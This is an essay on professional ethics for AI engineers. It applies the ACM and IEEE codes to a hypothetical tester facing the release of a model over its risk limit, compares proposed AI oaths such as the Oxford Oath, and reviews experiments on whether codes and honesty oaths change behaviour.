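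Ruth can apply both pieces of advice. The people who decide on the release may not know what 17.5 points on a planning exercise means, so she should explain it in terms of what a malicious user could now do. She could also propose a limited release, which might satisfy a manager who would never agree to a delay.

If he rejects every alternative, principle 2.6 lets her refuse to work on the release. It makes a professional's own ethical judgement "the final guide in deciding whether to work on the assignment".

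### Principles 3.1 and 3.7: the manager's duties

The third part of the code applies especially to leaders. ACM defines a leader as anyone in an organisation with influence or with teaching or managerial duties, so the term may include a senior tester as well as her manager.

Under Principle 3.1, leaders should make sure the public good is "the central concern" in all professional computing work and consider it explicitly at every stage, including testing and deployment. But a manager could consider the public good, decide that the risk was small and release the model anyway. The third draft made the public good "an explicit criterion for quality", which a product can fail. The final text makes it only "an explicit consideration", so Ruth has a weaker argument.

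Principle 3.4 is more useful to her. It says leaders should act when someone violates policies that reflect the code. It also says it is "ethically unacceptable" to design or implement processes that deliberately or negligently violate the code's principles, or tend to enable such violations. One late fix might not amount to a process, but regularly releasing models over the limit and repairing them later would.

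Principle 3.7 covers systems that become part of the infrastructure of society, in areas such as commerce, government and healthcare. A new product would not qualify in its first week, but a model that replaces an older version hospitals already use becomes part of their work immediately. Leaders then have an added responsibility to monitor how society uses it.

The principle ends by requiring computing professionals to ensure that someone develops appropriate standards of care where none exist. The second draft said only that there "may be" such a duty. Ruth can't write an industry standard in a week, but one would help her. Her company chose its own 10-point limit, and if it raised the limit to 20, she would have no outside standard to show that 20 was too high.

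### Principles 4.1 and 4.2: responding to a breach

Ruth may now believe that her manager is breaking the code. Under Principle 4.1, she should try to resolve the matter, including by raising it with him if that is reasonable. Talking to him first is sensible because he may not have noticed that the release would violate company policy as well as worry the testing team.

Under principle 4.2, an ACM member who recognises a breach "should consider reporting the violation to the ACM". Ruth can therefore comply without filing a complaint, as long as she considers it. A complaint would not stop the release, because ACM has no power over the company's products and can only act on her manager's membership.

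### The IEEE duty to disclose promptly

IEEE's code addresses Ruth's problem in one clause, in which members agree "to disclose promptly factors that might endanger the public or the environment". This duty applies whether or not leaders have failed to act, and the code does not require a careful assessment first. The code also has no confidentiality rule that could conflict with the duty. In these respects it is stricter than ACM's.

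The word "might" covers a result that is probably over the limit. "Promptly" rules out waiting for the release, and probably for the second test as well. Ruth could meet the literal wording by telling her manager on the day she gets the result. But the same clause requires her to hold public safety paramount, and informing only the person who has decided to go ahead would be an odd way to do that.

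IEEE members also agree to be "honest and realistic in stating claims or estimates based on available data", which has much the same effect as ACM's rule on honesty. A separate clause forbids injuring someone's reputation or employment by "false or malicious actions", so an accurate report made in good faith does not violate it, even if the report embarrasses the manager.

The IEEE code is less helpful if Ruth wants to take the result outside the company. Members agree to avoid "unlawful conduct in professional activities", with no exception for a compelling ethical reason like the one in ACM's principle 2.3. Whether breaking a confidentiality agreement counts as unlawful conduct may depend on the agreement and on the law where she works. She would need a lawyer's advice, and might have trouble getting it within the week.

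IEEE members also agree not to retaliate against anyone who reports a violation of the code. ACM's code has no equivalent sentence, and Ruth's manager has joined only ACM.

### Recent guidance on AI

Neither society appears to have revised its code in 2025 or 2026. The current IEEE text incorporates revisions through June 2020 (IEEE, 2020). *Participant Behavior* (2026), which IEEE's standards association (IEEE SA) approved in January 2026, summarises the core principles as integrity, fair treatment and avoiding injury to others, with no separate duty for AI. An earlier version of the IEEE code, on an IEEE conference website, requires the board to publish proposed changes at least three months before its final decision and to ask for comments, so a revision would be hard to miss.

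IEEE has been running events instead. IEEE SSIT's *Announcing IEEE Ethics Week 2026* (2026) describes a first week of talks and teaching materials, planned for September, with AI among the topics. IEEE SSIT hopes to hold the week every year. The talks and materials may help members understand their duties, but they would not give Ruth a new duty.

The Institution of Civil Engineers, the professional body for civil engineers in Britain, has moved faster, overhauling its code of conduct in April 2026. ICE (2026) cites the rise of AI as one of the emerging challenges behind the new rules.

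In the United States, the newest guidance is mostly for engineers who use AI as a tool. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* (2026), from the Idaho Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors, relays a position statement from NCEES, the national council of licensing boards, that the use of AI must prioritise public safety.

NSPE's ethics board took up the same subject in Case 24-2, one of five new cases announced in *PR PE Matters* (2025). The case, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*, describes an engineer who used one AI tool to draft a groundwater report and another to draft design plans. He checked the report thoroughly but only skimmed the plans, and the client found that they left out safety features required by local regulations.

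The board held that the engineer had acted unethically by sealing plans without properly directing and checking the work, though it did not object to the tools he used. It also criticised him for entering the client's information into an open AI system without permission, which it considered the same as making the information public. He had no duty to tell the client that he had used AI unless the contract required it, but the board favoured openness where AI had done a substantial part of the work. For Ruth, the lesson is not to paste her test results into another company's chatbot when she writes her report.

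Two older NSPE opinions are closer to her problem. In *Software Design Testing* (Case 96-4), an engineer had tested software for facilities such as nuclear plants and water works. The software met existing standards, but he knew that stricter ones were coming and that it might not meet them. More tests would delay it by at least six months, cost the company a lot of money and raise the public's utility bills in the meantime. The company asked him whether it should do the tests.

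The board held that he had to recommend them and explain why. The costs mattered but needed separate consideration, and they were not a reason for him to change his technical advice. Ruth has a stronger case, since her model has failed a limit that already applies. She should therefore write her recommendation as if there were no release date, and let the people who decide weigh the delay. The opinion helps her less if they reject her advice, because the company in Case 96-4 wanted to be sure its software was safe.

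NSPE's *Public Health, Safety, and Welfare* (Case 16-5), which the board approved in 2017, applied the same reasoning to an engineer on a risk team for driverless cars. He had to express any safety concerns "clearly and unambiguously", look for technical ways to reduce the risks and, if necessary, propose further study before anyone used the system. The two opinions do not bind Ruth, who is not an NSPE member, but they are the nearest thing to precedents for a release decision.

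### What Ruth has to do

The table applies the two codes to the main choices open to Ruth and her manager. "Required" includes duties that the ACM code states with "should", which a person could depart from for a good enough reason.

| Action | ACM code | IEEE code |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth reports the result to someone who can stop the release | Required, with "must" | Disclosure required, recipient open |
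| Ruth states the result and its uncertainty honestly | Required | Required |
| Ruth refuses to work on the release | Permitted | Not mentioned |
| Ruth tells a public authority after the company has refused to act | Permitted, and arguably required | Arguably required, if lawful |
| Ruth gives the test results to a newspaper | Forbidden on the ordinary reading of 1.7 | Open |
| Ruth publishes the model's answers about weapons | Forbidden in effect, because it risks harm | Forbidden in effect, because safety is paramount |
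| The manager releases the model over the company's limit | Forbidden without a compelling ethical justification | Does not bind him |

The hardest of these choices is whether to tell a public authority. Suppose everyone up to the chief executive has read Ruth's report and decided to release the model anyway. A careful reader of the ACM code could conclude that she has done her duty. She reported a major risk to the people who could resolve it, and the code says only that whistleblowing "may be necessary". The task force chose flexible wording so that members could use their judgement. Ruth may reasonably decide that a result with a one-in-five chance of being wrong does not justify breaking a contract.

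Another reader could start from the preamble, which makes the public good the paramount consideration. If the danger is a biological weapon and nobody inside the company will act, the conditions for whistleblowing seem to be met. On this reading, whistleblowing, which the code says "may be necessary", is necessary in this case. A four-in-five chance that the model is over the limit is also much more than the "signs" of risk that principle 1.2 requires.

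The second reader probably has the better view of what Ruth ought to do, at least if she can find an authority able to handle the information safely, and the first of what ACM could fairly punish her for not doing. A professional society that wants engineers in her position to go outside the company should use "must" for that duty, name the office to notify and say how long before a release they have to notify it.

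## Wording an oath for scientists and AI practitioners

An oath has to be short enough to say aloud, so its drafters can't attach detailed guidance to each promise the way ACM did with its principles. Most proposed oaths for AI practitioners are based on the doctors' oath, and some change little more than the nouns.

### What doctors promise

The Hippocratic oath is a Greek text written between the fifth and third centuries BC. A new physician swore by the healing gods to treat his teacher like a parent, to help the sick and to keep their secrets. He also promised never to give anyone a deadly drug, even on request. As D'Agostino points out, the words "first, do no harm" do not appear in the oath, though the idea does.

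Many medical schools now use a version of the Hippocratic Oath by Louis Lasagna, a dean at Tufts University, which Weaver (2020) reprints in *Everything Is Not Terminator*. Lasagna wrote it in 1964 and left out the gods and the ban on deadly drugs. Doctors who take it promise to "tread with care in matters of life and death", to respect patients' privacy and not to be ashamed of saying "I know not". It would be hard to prove that a doctor had broken most of these promises, but licensing boards can deal with careless doctors. An AI engineer who took an equally gentle oath would have no such board to answer to.

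Writers on AI oaths disagree about how many medical schools still use the Hippocratic oath. Weaver agrees with D'Agostino that most do not require it. Siafakas, in *Do we need a Hippocratic Oath for artificial intelligence scientists?*, writes that most schools in the Western world still use it, and cites a study of the oaths US schools administered in 2000. Nearly every school probably has its students recite some kind of oath, but few are likely to use the ancient text or to refuse a degree to a student who stayed silent.

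The ceremony matters to the people who take part. Suskind (2025), in *AI Engineers Need Their Own Hippocratic Oath. Here's What It Should Say*, describes her son's white coat ceremony at the University of Chicago, where parents who were doctors stood and recited the oath with their children. Suskind, who is a surgeon, wants AI engineers to have the same sense of belonging to something larger than a company.

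### Oaths for scientists

In 1968 the philosopher Karl Popper told a congress in Vienna that science students should make a pledge like the Hippocratic oath. He kept the three-part structure he found in the original. The student would promise to help knowledge grow, to respect teachers and other scientists, and to put loyalty to humanity above both. Popper compared this loyalty to a doctor's loyalty to patients, and later drafters have often repeated the comparison.

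Many of those drafters were worried about weapons. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) counted sixteen twentieth-century oaths for scientists or engineers, most written after 1970. Science for Peace's *An Oath for Scientists?* reprints several from the late 1980s. The Buenos Aires oath, promoted by a group of mostly Argentine astrophysicists, has scientists rely on their own "personal belief and social responsibility" to decide whether their research serves society and peace. David Krieger of the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation wrote a stricter oath in 1988, in which scientists promise never to contribute knowingly to weapons and to speak out against destructive research. A British oath had three Nobel laureates among its first 19 signatories, according to The Scientist's *Scientists Urged to Sign Ethics Oath*.

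The narrowest pledge of the period was the easiest to check. Its signers promised not to knowingly do research or teaching that would further the development of chemical and biological warfare agents, a subject on which biologists and chemists have since written fuller codes. A colleague who found such a project among a signer's grants would know that the signer had broken the pledge. A scientist who took the Buenos Aires oath, however, could work on a missile without breaking his word if he sincerely believed that it served peace.

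Science for Peace also describes a graduation pledge that began at Humboldt State in California in 1987. Graduates promise to look into the social and environmental consequences of any job they consider. The promise is modest, but it applies when engineers have the most freedom, because they don't yet have a salary to lose.

Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize, brought the idea of an oath for scientists to a wider audience in 1999. He made his case in *Science* and at greater length in Physics World. In the Physics World article, *The social conscience of scientists* (Rotblat, 1999), he argued that scientists had acquired a role towards humanity somewhat like a doctor's towards a patient. He wanted universities to teach ethics to science students and have them take a pledge at graduation. He accepted, according to Times Higher Education's *Rotblat pushes for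 an ethics oath*, that the pledge would hardly be binding, but he hoped it would make young scientists think hard before choosing their research.

The wording Rotblat recommended came from the US student branch of Pugwash, a movement of scientists that had campaigned against nuclear weapons since 1957. Signers promise not to use their education "for any purpose intended to harm human beings or the environment", and to consider the ethical implications of their work before they act. Rotblat thought this ruled out a career in chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The biologist Lewis Wolpert, who opposed the pledge, thought it ruled out any work for the army or the defence industry, and asked whether Western scientists should have refused to build the atom bomb if that meant Germany built one first. The pledge doesn't mention weapons, so a physicist at a weapons laboratory could sign it in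 good faith, believing that the purpose of the bomb is to prevent a war.

The word "intended" would let most AI engineers off too. People who train a chatbot seldom intend a stranger to use it for fraud.

Wolpert also argued that scientific knowledge is neutral and that nobody can foresee its uses. The biologists who moved nuclei between frog cells in the 1960s wanted to know whether developing cells lose genes, and the cloned frogs were incidental. He thought scientists should publish what they know and leave the decisions to elected representatives. This view suits embryologists better than AI engineers. Wolpert accepted that ethical questions arise when somebody uses science to make a product, which is what engineers do when they build a chatbot. Publishing everything would also be a bad rule for an engineer with results like Ruth's.

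Signers of the Pugwash pledge can now edit the sample text and decide for themselves what counts as ethical, according to Student Pugwash USA's *The Pugwash Pledge*, so two signers may promise different things. In return, they do eight to ten hours of study and submit an essay or similar project on how they will apply the pledge. The organisation sends back projects that show too little commitment.

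### Whether an oath is just publicity

In 2007 David King, the British government's chief scientific adviser, launched a code of seven principles under the headings of rigour, respect and responsibility. Newspapers called it a Hippocratic oath for scientists, but scientists were not required to swear to it. It was not meant to replace the codes of particular professions, according to the Council for Science and Technology's *Rigour, respect and responsibility* (2007). Under one of its principles, scientists must not knowingly mislead others about scientific matters or allow others to be misled. An AI engineer who read a false claim about her model's safety in a company press release would break this principle by keeping quiet.

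King wanted the code to help scientists keep their "social licence to operate" (quoted in Government Office for Science, *Rigour Respect Responsibility*). *A Scientist's Oath* (Bettridge et al., 2018) likewise proposed an oath to send the public "a clear message" about scientists' ideals. Such reasons invite the complaint that an oath is publicity. At an AAAS meeting on the subject in 2000, one objection was that an oath would make scientists look good without changing what they did. John Nosta, who sat on a Google health advisory board, told D’Agostino that an oath for AI felt like a "feel good" tactic.

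Wanting the public's trust is reasonable, but an oath can win trust that its takers have not earned. An AI company could film two thousand engineers reciting a vague promise without changing its model or delaying the release. If the promise were specific, journalists could at least ask whether anyone had broken it. A society that owns the wording could also forbid employers to mention the oath in advertising, which would deter companies that wanted it only for publicity.

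### The engineers' rings

Canadian engineers have had their own ceremony since 1925. Herbert Haultain, a mining engineer at the University of Toronto, asked Rudyard Kipling to write it. In the traditional text, new engineers promise on their honour and "Cold Iron" not to let bad workmanship or faulty material pass in their work. They also ask pardon for the failures they are sure to have. Each receives a plain ring, originally made of iron, and wears it on the little finger of the working hand, where it rubs against the desk as they draw or write.

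The Order of the Engineer brought a similar ceremony to the United States in 1970, with a stainless steel ring. Its members promise to take part only in honest enterprises and to give their skill without reservation for the public good when it is needed. This wording is broader than Kipling's and harder to apply. For example, an engineer who approves a cracked beam knows he has passed faulty material, but he may still consider his firm an honest enterprise.

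Neither ceremony carries a penalty for breaking the promise. Kipling's text has an advantage over the medical oaths, though, because the promise is about the work and the witnesses are other engineers, who can recognize bad work.

### The drafts for AI

*Should Data Scientists Adhere to a Hippocratic Oath?* (Simonite, 2018) reported that a book on AI and society, published by Microsoft in January 2018, suggested "it could make sense" to bind programmers to a pledge like the one doctors take. Later that year Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, wrote such a pledge. He followed Lasagna's oath almost line by line, but replaced its warning against overtreatment and therapeutic nihilism with one against too much optimism and ill-informed pessimism. He also added a promise that AI practitioners would consider how their work affects fairness. Two of his lines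 begin "My AI will", which is strange in an oath, since people can only promise what they will do themselves. VentureBeat's *For the sake of us all, AI practitioners need a Hippocratic oath* called for plainer wording, such as "don't make AI that kills people".

Weaver, a lawyer, reprints Etzioni's draft oath and objects that it is still recognizably modeled on a medical oath. He also reprints a contract that an AI school in Barcelona required its students to sign, and finds it unrealistically altruistic. His own version has ten promises, all about "my work".

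Siafakas, a professor of thoracic medicine in Crete, published an oath in 2021 that includes several outright bans. He admits that the Hippocratic oath did not prevent the crimes of Nazi doctors or the Tuskegee study, in which US researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated. But he believes that a person who takes an oath will most likely feel bound by it, a claim that experiments can test. He would take away offenders' right to work in AI, though AI practitioners are not yet licensed.

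Two more drafts appeared in 2025. *The Oath of Researchers and Developers* (Gams, 2025) attaches an explanation and examples to each of seven promises. Suskind calls hers the Hinton Oath, after Geoffrey Hinton, the AI pioneer who has warned that people may lose control of the systems they build. *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (Sharma, 2025) uses that name for a licensing plan.

The Oxford Oath has had the most public drafting process. According to Drake's *Why does the world need an AI Oath?* (2026), people in the industry had approached Oxford's theology faculty for ethical guidance. The Oxford Collaboration on Theology and Artificial Intelligence (OCTAI) then held a workshop on 22 and 23 September 2025 (OCTAI, *Looking Ahead*, 2025). Theologians, engineers and lawyers there worked from a first draft and a paper on lessons from the medical profession. In 2026 OCTAI put the text on GitHub, a website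 where programmers edit shared files, so that anyone could propose a change. OCTAI names only two contributors there, both of whom had taken part in its workshops, and thanks others from industry without naming them.

The oath has nine promises about disposition, vision and responsibility, followed by a promise to uphold them. OCTAI's *Oxford Open Letter on AI*, which also serves as the oath's preamble, had 97 confirmed signatories by May 2026. In June 2026, Drake said the group would spend some months on the oath before forming a fellowship of people who had taken it.

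The drafters disagree about whether there should be a single oath. Siafakas told D'Agostino that one universal oath would be much better than several. Spiros Margaris, a venture capitalist, told her that people should be allowed as many oaths as they come up with.

| Draft | Made to or before whom | Outright bans | Could anyone show a breach? | Refusing or reporting | Religious or secular |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
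| Etzioni, 2018 | Nobody named | Only on playing God | Hardly ever | Neither | Secular |
| Weaver, 2020 | Nobody named | None | Yes, if the engineer cannot explain an output | Neither | Secular |
| Siafakas, 2021 | Nobody named | Lethal weapons, cyberwar, data poisoning and others | Yes, for most of the bans | Refusing follows from the bans; must also prevent corrupt practices | Secular |
| Gams, 2025 | Nobody named | Fully autonomous weapons used on people, in an example | Yes, for faked data | Both, in the examples | Secular |
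| Suskind, 2025 | Nobody named | Uncontrollable tools, deceptive systems | Sometimes | Refusing follows from the bans | Secular |
| OCTAI's *Oxford Oath and open letter text* | God, or truth and conscience, with witnesses | None | Hardly, except for dishonesty about one's own work | Neither, though the letter mentions voicing conscience | Speaker's choice |

### A promise without a patient

A doctor's oath concerns a particular patient, who is usually in the room. An engineer who works on a hiring system affects job applicants, recruiters and the people whose old applications went into the training data, and these groups want different things. Daniel Roy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, told D'Agostino that the analogy with medicine was "too impoverished" to guide AI research.

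Drafters have tried to find a substitute for the patient in medical oaths. Weaver reprints a pledge that Phillip Laplante, a professor of software engineering, adapted from a nurses' pledge in 2004. It begins with a promise to do no harm "to the software entrusted to me". An engineer could keep that promise while maintaining a program that efficiently cheated pensioners.

Most of the others chose humanity as the recipient of the promise. Someone who receives a promise can normally release the person who made it, or complain if it is broken, but nobody can do either on behalf of all humanity.

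Weaver suggests putting the oath in staff handbooks, which would make it legally binding between the engineer and the company. But the company could then waive the oath the night before a release, when it matters most, which is a reason not to make the promise to an employer.

Kipling's ceremony for engineers offers a better model than the medical oath, which fits AI poorly because AI engineers have no patients. Civil engineers seldom meet the people who drive over their bridges either, but they still promise not to use bad steel. An AI engineer can promise how she will do her own work, before a few named colleagues who could tell if she broke that promise. At least one of them should work elsewhere, because colleagues at the same company share her deadlines and may own its stock.

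### Bans and the breadth of "do no harm"

A chatbot that has 100 million users and leaves one in a million of them worse off harms 100 people. If an oath to "do no harm" covers this harm, everyone who worked on the chatbot has broken it, including the engineer who reduced the number from a thousand. If the oath covers only intended harm, probably nobody has broken it. A surgeon also causes harm, but mostly to the patient, who has agreed to the operation and stands to gain from it, whereas the chatbot benefits some people and harms others.

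Listing banned acts avoids this problem but creates smaller ones. Siafakas has AI scientists swear never to use AI to develop lethal weapons of any kind. Gams accepts military work unless it is clear that the harm outweighs the benefits, and forbids, for example, a fully autonomous weapon for use on people and an AI with a decisive role in using nuclear bombs. An engineer who improves the aim of a missile that a soldier fires would break Siafakas's oath but perhaps not Gams's.

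Bans also apply to people their writers probably did not have in mind. Siafakas forbids data poisoning, which means corrupting the data that a model learns from, but security researchers poison data to test defences against it. Suskind forbids tools that people cannot oversee, control or reverse. Once a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, anyone can keep a copy and the company can't recall it. Read literally, her oath would stop engineers from releasing any open-weight model, a promise many AI researchers would refuse to make. She offers her wording as a starting point for people who know the field better, and they would have to settle this line.

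Some proposed promises are impossible to keep. Weaver would have developers understand how their work functions "in all ways" and be able to explain any particular output. Nobody can do that for a large language model, so an honest engineer would soon break the oath and might then take the rest of it less seriously. Siafakas requires scientists to take all necessary steps against corrupt practices, even if their lives are in danger, and to use AI to improve space travel. Both are a lot to ask of someone whose job is, for example, scheduling hospital appointments.

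Other promises are almost impossible to break, usually because of the verb. Weaver's developers promise to "remember" that people's information should be used only as they have agreed. A developer could remember this and still sell the data without their agreement. Suskind's engineers promise to ask, before deployment, who benefits and who bears the risks, and they keep the promise whatever the answer is. Verbs like "consider" and "seek" have the same weakness. A drafter who wants a promise to have some force should choose verbs for acts that other people can see, such as "approve", "sign", "publish" or "tell".

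### Refusing and reporting

A promise not to build something commits the engineer to refusing the task, but it doesn't help her when a colleague accepts it. The Barcelona contract includes a general promise to "disobey unjust requests". In *A nerdocratic oath*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson begins his own version with refusal, promising never to let anyone make him a cog. He will do his part for a project only if he is satisfied that its broader goals are at worst morally neutral. This has much the same effect as ACM's principle 2.6.

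Promises to report danger are rarer. Laplante's oath even makes reporting harder, because the engineer promises to keep everything she learns at work confidential, with no exception for danger.

Gams goes furthest in the other direction, requiring researchers to deal with a colleague's serious flaws or unethical practices even when doing so harms them, and to insist on removing people who do not follow the oath from scientific posts. But his examples of what scientists must defend include contested claims about how they should speak of sex and gender, so a researcher could lose her position for disagreeing with him. Participants at the AAAS meeting had worried that somebody might use an oath to suppress research. A duty to report dangerous acts carries much less of this risk than a duty to report colleagues for their views.

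When conscience and the profession conflict, signatories of the Oxford letter say only that they will "exercise wisdom in giving voice to conscience", and they acknowledge that some people have much less power to speak out than others. Drake explains that most people who work in AI are not leaders and have limited agency. The wording is fair to junior engineers who depend on their salaries, but it also lets anyone justify silence as wisdom. A drafter could instead match the promise to the job. Everyone who took the oath would promise to tell one named person about a danger, and only those with the authority to approve a release would promise to withhold approval.

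### God, conscience and witnesses

The Oxford Oath begins either "In the presence of God" or in the light of truth and the speaker's own conscience. Both versions also include witnesses. A believer who makes a vague promise before God thinks that somebody will know whether she has kept it. A person who swears by her own conscience has to judge that herself, so she has more need of a promise that other people can check.

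Offering both forms suits an industry with staff of many religions and none. Some people also refuse on principle to swear any oath, a point also raised at the AAAS meeting. The Oxford wording accommodates them with "I make these commitments" instead of "I swear".

The preamble is a bigger obstacle. OCTAI's *Methodology* describes the open letter as free of specifically religious commitments, but the letter states that intelligence does not give artificial systems equal moral worth with humans. An atheist may well agree, but a philosopher who thinks that an intelligent enough machine would deserve equal consideration cannot sign, whatever her religion and however carefully she would test a model. An oath about conduct at work doesn't need to settle whether machines could have equal moral worth.

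### Rewriting one line of the Oxford Oath

The first promise under "Vision" in the Oxford Oath is "I will make my work governable and an enabler of proper human judgement." An engineer could take this promise seriously and still not know what it requires in her daily work. If a colleague accused her of breaking it, they could argue at length about what "governable" means.

Here is a version for engineers who work on AI agents, meaning systems that carry out tasks without a person approving each step:

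> I will not approve the release of an AI agent unless a named person can shut it down and has done so in a test of that version. If I learn that my employer has released one without this test, I will object in writing within two days.

Anyone with access to the company's files could check this in an afternoon, using the record of who approved the release and either the log of the shutdown test or, if there was no test, the engineer's dated message. The line also covers refusing and reporting, which the original does not.

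The new wording drops human judgement entirely, so an agent that did schoolchildren's homework would pass as long as someone could turn it off. It also ignores a model that turned down loan applications with no right of appeal, which is arguably ungovernable but isn't an agent. The first sentence doesn't apply to the many engineers who never approve a release, and they are the people Drake most wants to reach. An engineer could also watch a single shutdown test and stop thinking about control, while the original wording might have kept her wondering what else could go wrong.

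Fewer people would take the new version. Nobody can shut down every copy of an open-weight agent, so engineers who believe in publishing weights would have to refuse it. They can accept "governable" and interpret it in their own way. The new version will also age badly, since a rule about versions and two-day deadlines may look dated within ten years, and Drake hopes for an oath that lasts as the Hippocratic oath has.

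One way to recover some of this is to divide the work between an oath and a code. The engineer could say aloud, after the original line, "I will not approve the release of a system that nobody can stop", and a code could define stopping and set the test and the deadline. The society could then update the code without holding another ceremony. But an engineer shouldn't have to promise to obey rules that others may later rewrite, so the oath would need to name the edition of the code in force on the day she takes it.

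## Testing whether codes and oaths change conduct

Siafakas expects an oath to bind whoever takes it, and ACM wants its code to guide decisions. Researchers have tested both ideas. Software developers who read the ACM code gave much the same answers to hypothetical cases as developers who did not. Short promises of honesty modestly reduced cheating in games, and Dutch bankers seem to have given better advice after being reminded of their oath. None of these experiments required anyone to refuse a manager's order, which is the most important thing for a code for AI engineers to get people to do.

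### The ACM code in eleven scenarios

In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers to imagine that they had just joined a company as lead developer. The students received extra credit, and a survey firm recruited the professionals, who had at least five years' experience. Each participant read one of two randomly assigned descriptions of the company. In one, read by 78 participants, the ACM code was the backbone of the company's culture, and a short version of the code followed with a link to the full text. The other 90 participants read only that the company had strong ethical standards.

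All participants then worked through 11 scenarios, choosing one of two actions or "unsure" for each. Seven scenarios came from questions that programmers had posted on an online forum, and four from an earlier experiment with business students. The team compared the groups on each scenario, separately for students and professionals, and found no significant difference on any of them. Excluding the students who had barely looked at the code did not change this result.

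One scenario resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which cars ran cleanly only when their software detected an emissions test. Although the code tells people to be honest, 21 of the 49 professionals who had seen it were willing to write software of this kind, as were 21 of the 56 who had not.

None of the 19 students who mentioned afterwards that they recognised the scandal would write the software, but 12 of the other 44 would. Students were not randomly assigned to know about the scandal, so those who recognised it may simply have been more conscientious. Still, McNamara and colleagues suggest that well-known cases might influence developers more than a list of principles does. This would be easy to test by giving one group the code of ethics and another the story of the scandal.

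A later trial also found that a code of ethics made no measurable difference. *Codes of ethics in IT* (2025) describes an experiment in which 225 IT students and professionals answered questions about dilemmas and about their own morals, some after receiving a multimedia version of ACM's 2018 code.

Both experiments tested a weak intervention. Participants looked at a code once, alone, and answered a questionnaire soon afterwards. They had not discussed the code with colleagues, and they did not risk expulsion from a professional society. In the 2018 experiment, the comparison group had also read that the company cared about ethics, so the result shows only what the ACM code adds to a general appeal. Both questionnaires recorded what people thought they would do, and people may act less bravely than they predict.

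### The effects that a small study can miss

The power of a study is its chance of detecting an effect that really exists, and researchers usually aim for 80 percent. Suppose that 84 people see a code, 84 do not, and each answers a single yes-or-no question on which opinion is evenly split. The standard error, which measures how far chance alone typically pushes the two groups apart, is

√(0.25/84 + 0.25/84) ≈ 0.077, or 7.7 percentage points.

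For a study of this size to have an 80 percent chance of a result that is significant at the 5 percent level, the true gap has to be about 2.8 standard errors, or roughly 22 points (2.8 × 7.7). This means the code would have to change the answer of more than one person in five. If it changed the answer of one person in ten, the study would detect the effect only about one time in four.

This is a rough guide to the 2018 experiment. McNamara and colleagues lost statistical power by testing students and professionals separately. The same calculation gives a smallest detectable effect of about 27 points for the professionals and 35 for the students, and the correction for testing 11 scenarios makes both figures larger. But 11 answers from one person contain more information than one. If the team had graded each answer as better or worse and given each person an average score, it could have detected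 a much smaller effect, perhaps 9 points if a person's answers were only weakly related (a correlation of 0.1). However, the questionnaire offered two actions and "unsure", with no grades.

In the scenario about a responsibility to report, 74 percent of the students and professionals with the code chose the first action, compared with 62 percent of those without it. A sample of 168 people is too small to tell whether this 12-point gap was chance or a real effect of the code. The 2025 trial could reliably detect only gaps of about 19 points or more on a single question. Even if both experiments had asked the same question and pooled their answers, they could have reliably detected only gaps of 14 points or more.

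*The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), a critical review of AI guidelines, overstates the main finding of the 2018 experiment when it says that the effectiveness of codes "is almost zero". Emerson Murphy-Hill, one of the experimenters, told NC State (2018) only that they "were unable to find any effect". The two null results make it unlikely that reading the ACM code transforms most people's decisions, but they don't rule out an effect of five or ten points. An effect of that size would be well worth having, since the code costs almost nothing to hand out.

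### Company codes

Older research on codes at work is more encouraging, but no more conclusive. McNamara and colleagues list eight studies of simulated decisions in other fields. In six, people made fewer unethical decisions when there was a code. The other two, including the business-student experiment that McNamara's team adapted, showed no significant effect. This count gives small studies as much weight as large ones. Journals also tend to prefer positive results, so some studies that found no effect may never have been published.

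A 1996 study by Susan Harrington found that codes did little to prevent computer abuse, such as writing viruses or sabotaging a competitor's security, among staff who worked with information systems. People's readiness to deny responsibility had a larger effect. This finding is relevant to AI companies because a release involves so many people that almost anyone can say someone else made the decision. A code that names the person who must approve each safety test at least makes this excuse harder to use.

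### Which promises reduced cheating

Far more people have taken part in experiments on oaths. Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues tested 21 promises of honesty on 21,506 people in Britain and the United States in *I Solemnly Swear I'm Up To Good* (2024), published as *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content* (2025). Participants, recruited online, earned a little money by sorting numbers, then reported their earnings and paid 35 percent of that amount in tax, which went to the Red Cross. They could keep more by reporting less. The measure of honesty was tax compliance, meaning reported income as a share of actual income.

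Between 900 and about 1,030 people made each promise, and 953 made none. Ten of the 21 promises raised compliance significantly, by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points. The table gives the results for some of them.

| What people promised | Average compliance | Share who misreported |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 82.3% | 31.3% |
| Honest information, to earn fellow citizens' trust | 82.7% | 28.8% |
| Honest information, sworn "upon my honor" | 84.5% | 28.1% |
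| Honest information "in this study" (the plain oath) | 85.0% | 27.5% |
| The same, after agreeing that dishonest reporting is fraudulent | 88.2% | 22.2% |
| The same, after agreeing that misreporting is forbidden | 89.4% | 21.5% |
| Honest information when reporting final income from the sorting task | 89.7% | 18.5% |

The most effective promise named the exact act and cut lost tax from 21.9 to 11.6 percent of the amount due. The top result among 21 candidates usually owes something to luck, and correcting for this reduces the promise's effect from 8.5 points to 7.4. Other successful promises defined dishonesty, described how much harm it did or mentioned what most people do. Appeals to honour, trust, empathy or good character did little. Zickfeld and colleagues suspect that this is because nobody was watching, and that such appeals may work better in public.

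The ranking is uncertain because none of the other 20 promises did significantly better than the plain oath after correction for the number of comparisons. The evidence that promises help is therefore stronger than the evidence for any one wording. Still, the ranking fits the advice to write oaths about acts that other people can see. It suggests that "I will not approve the release of a system that nobody can stop" is more likely to work than a promise to make one's work governable.

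Drafters shouldn't rely on instinct to choose the wording. Behavioural scientists, finance workers and members of the public tried to predict which promises would work best. None of these groups ranked them much better than chance, and neither did the researchers who had proposed the wordings.

People who retyped the promise were about as honest overall as those who ticked a box, although retyping raised the gain from the best promise from 5.0 points to 12.6. Placement made a small difference, with compliance averaging 87.4 percent when people made the promise just before reporting their income and 85.0 percent when they made it before the sorting task. If a delay of one short task matters at all, a promise made at graduation may have little effect when an engineer faces a difficult release ten years later. IESE Insight's *Honesty oaths can help companies curb dishonest behavior*, from the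 business school of one of the researchers, advises companies to place an oath close to the act it concerns. An AI company could print one above the signature on each safety report.

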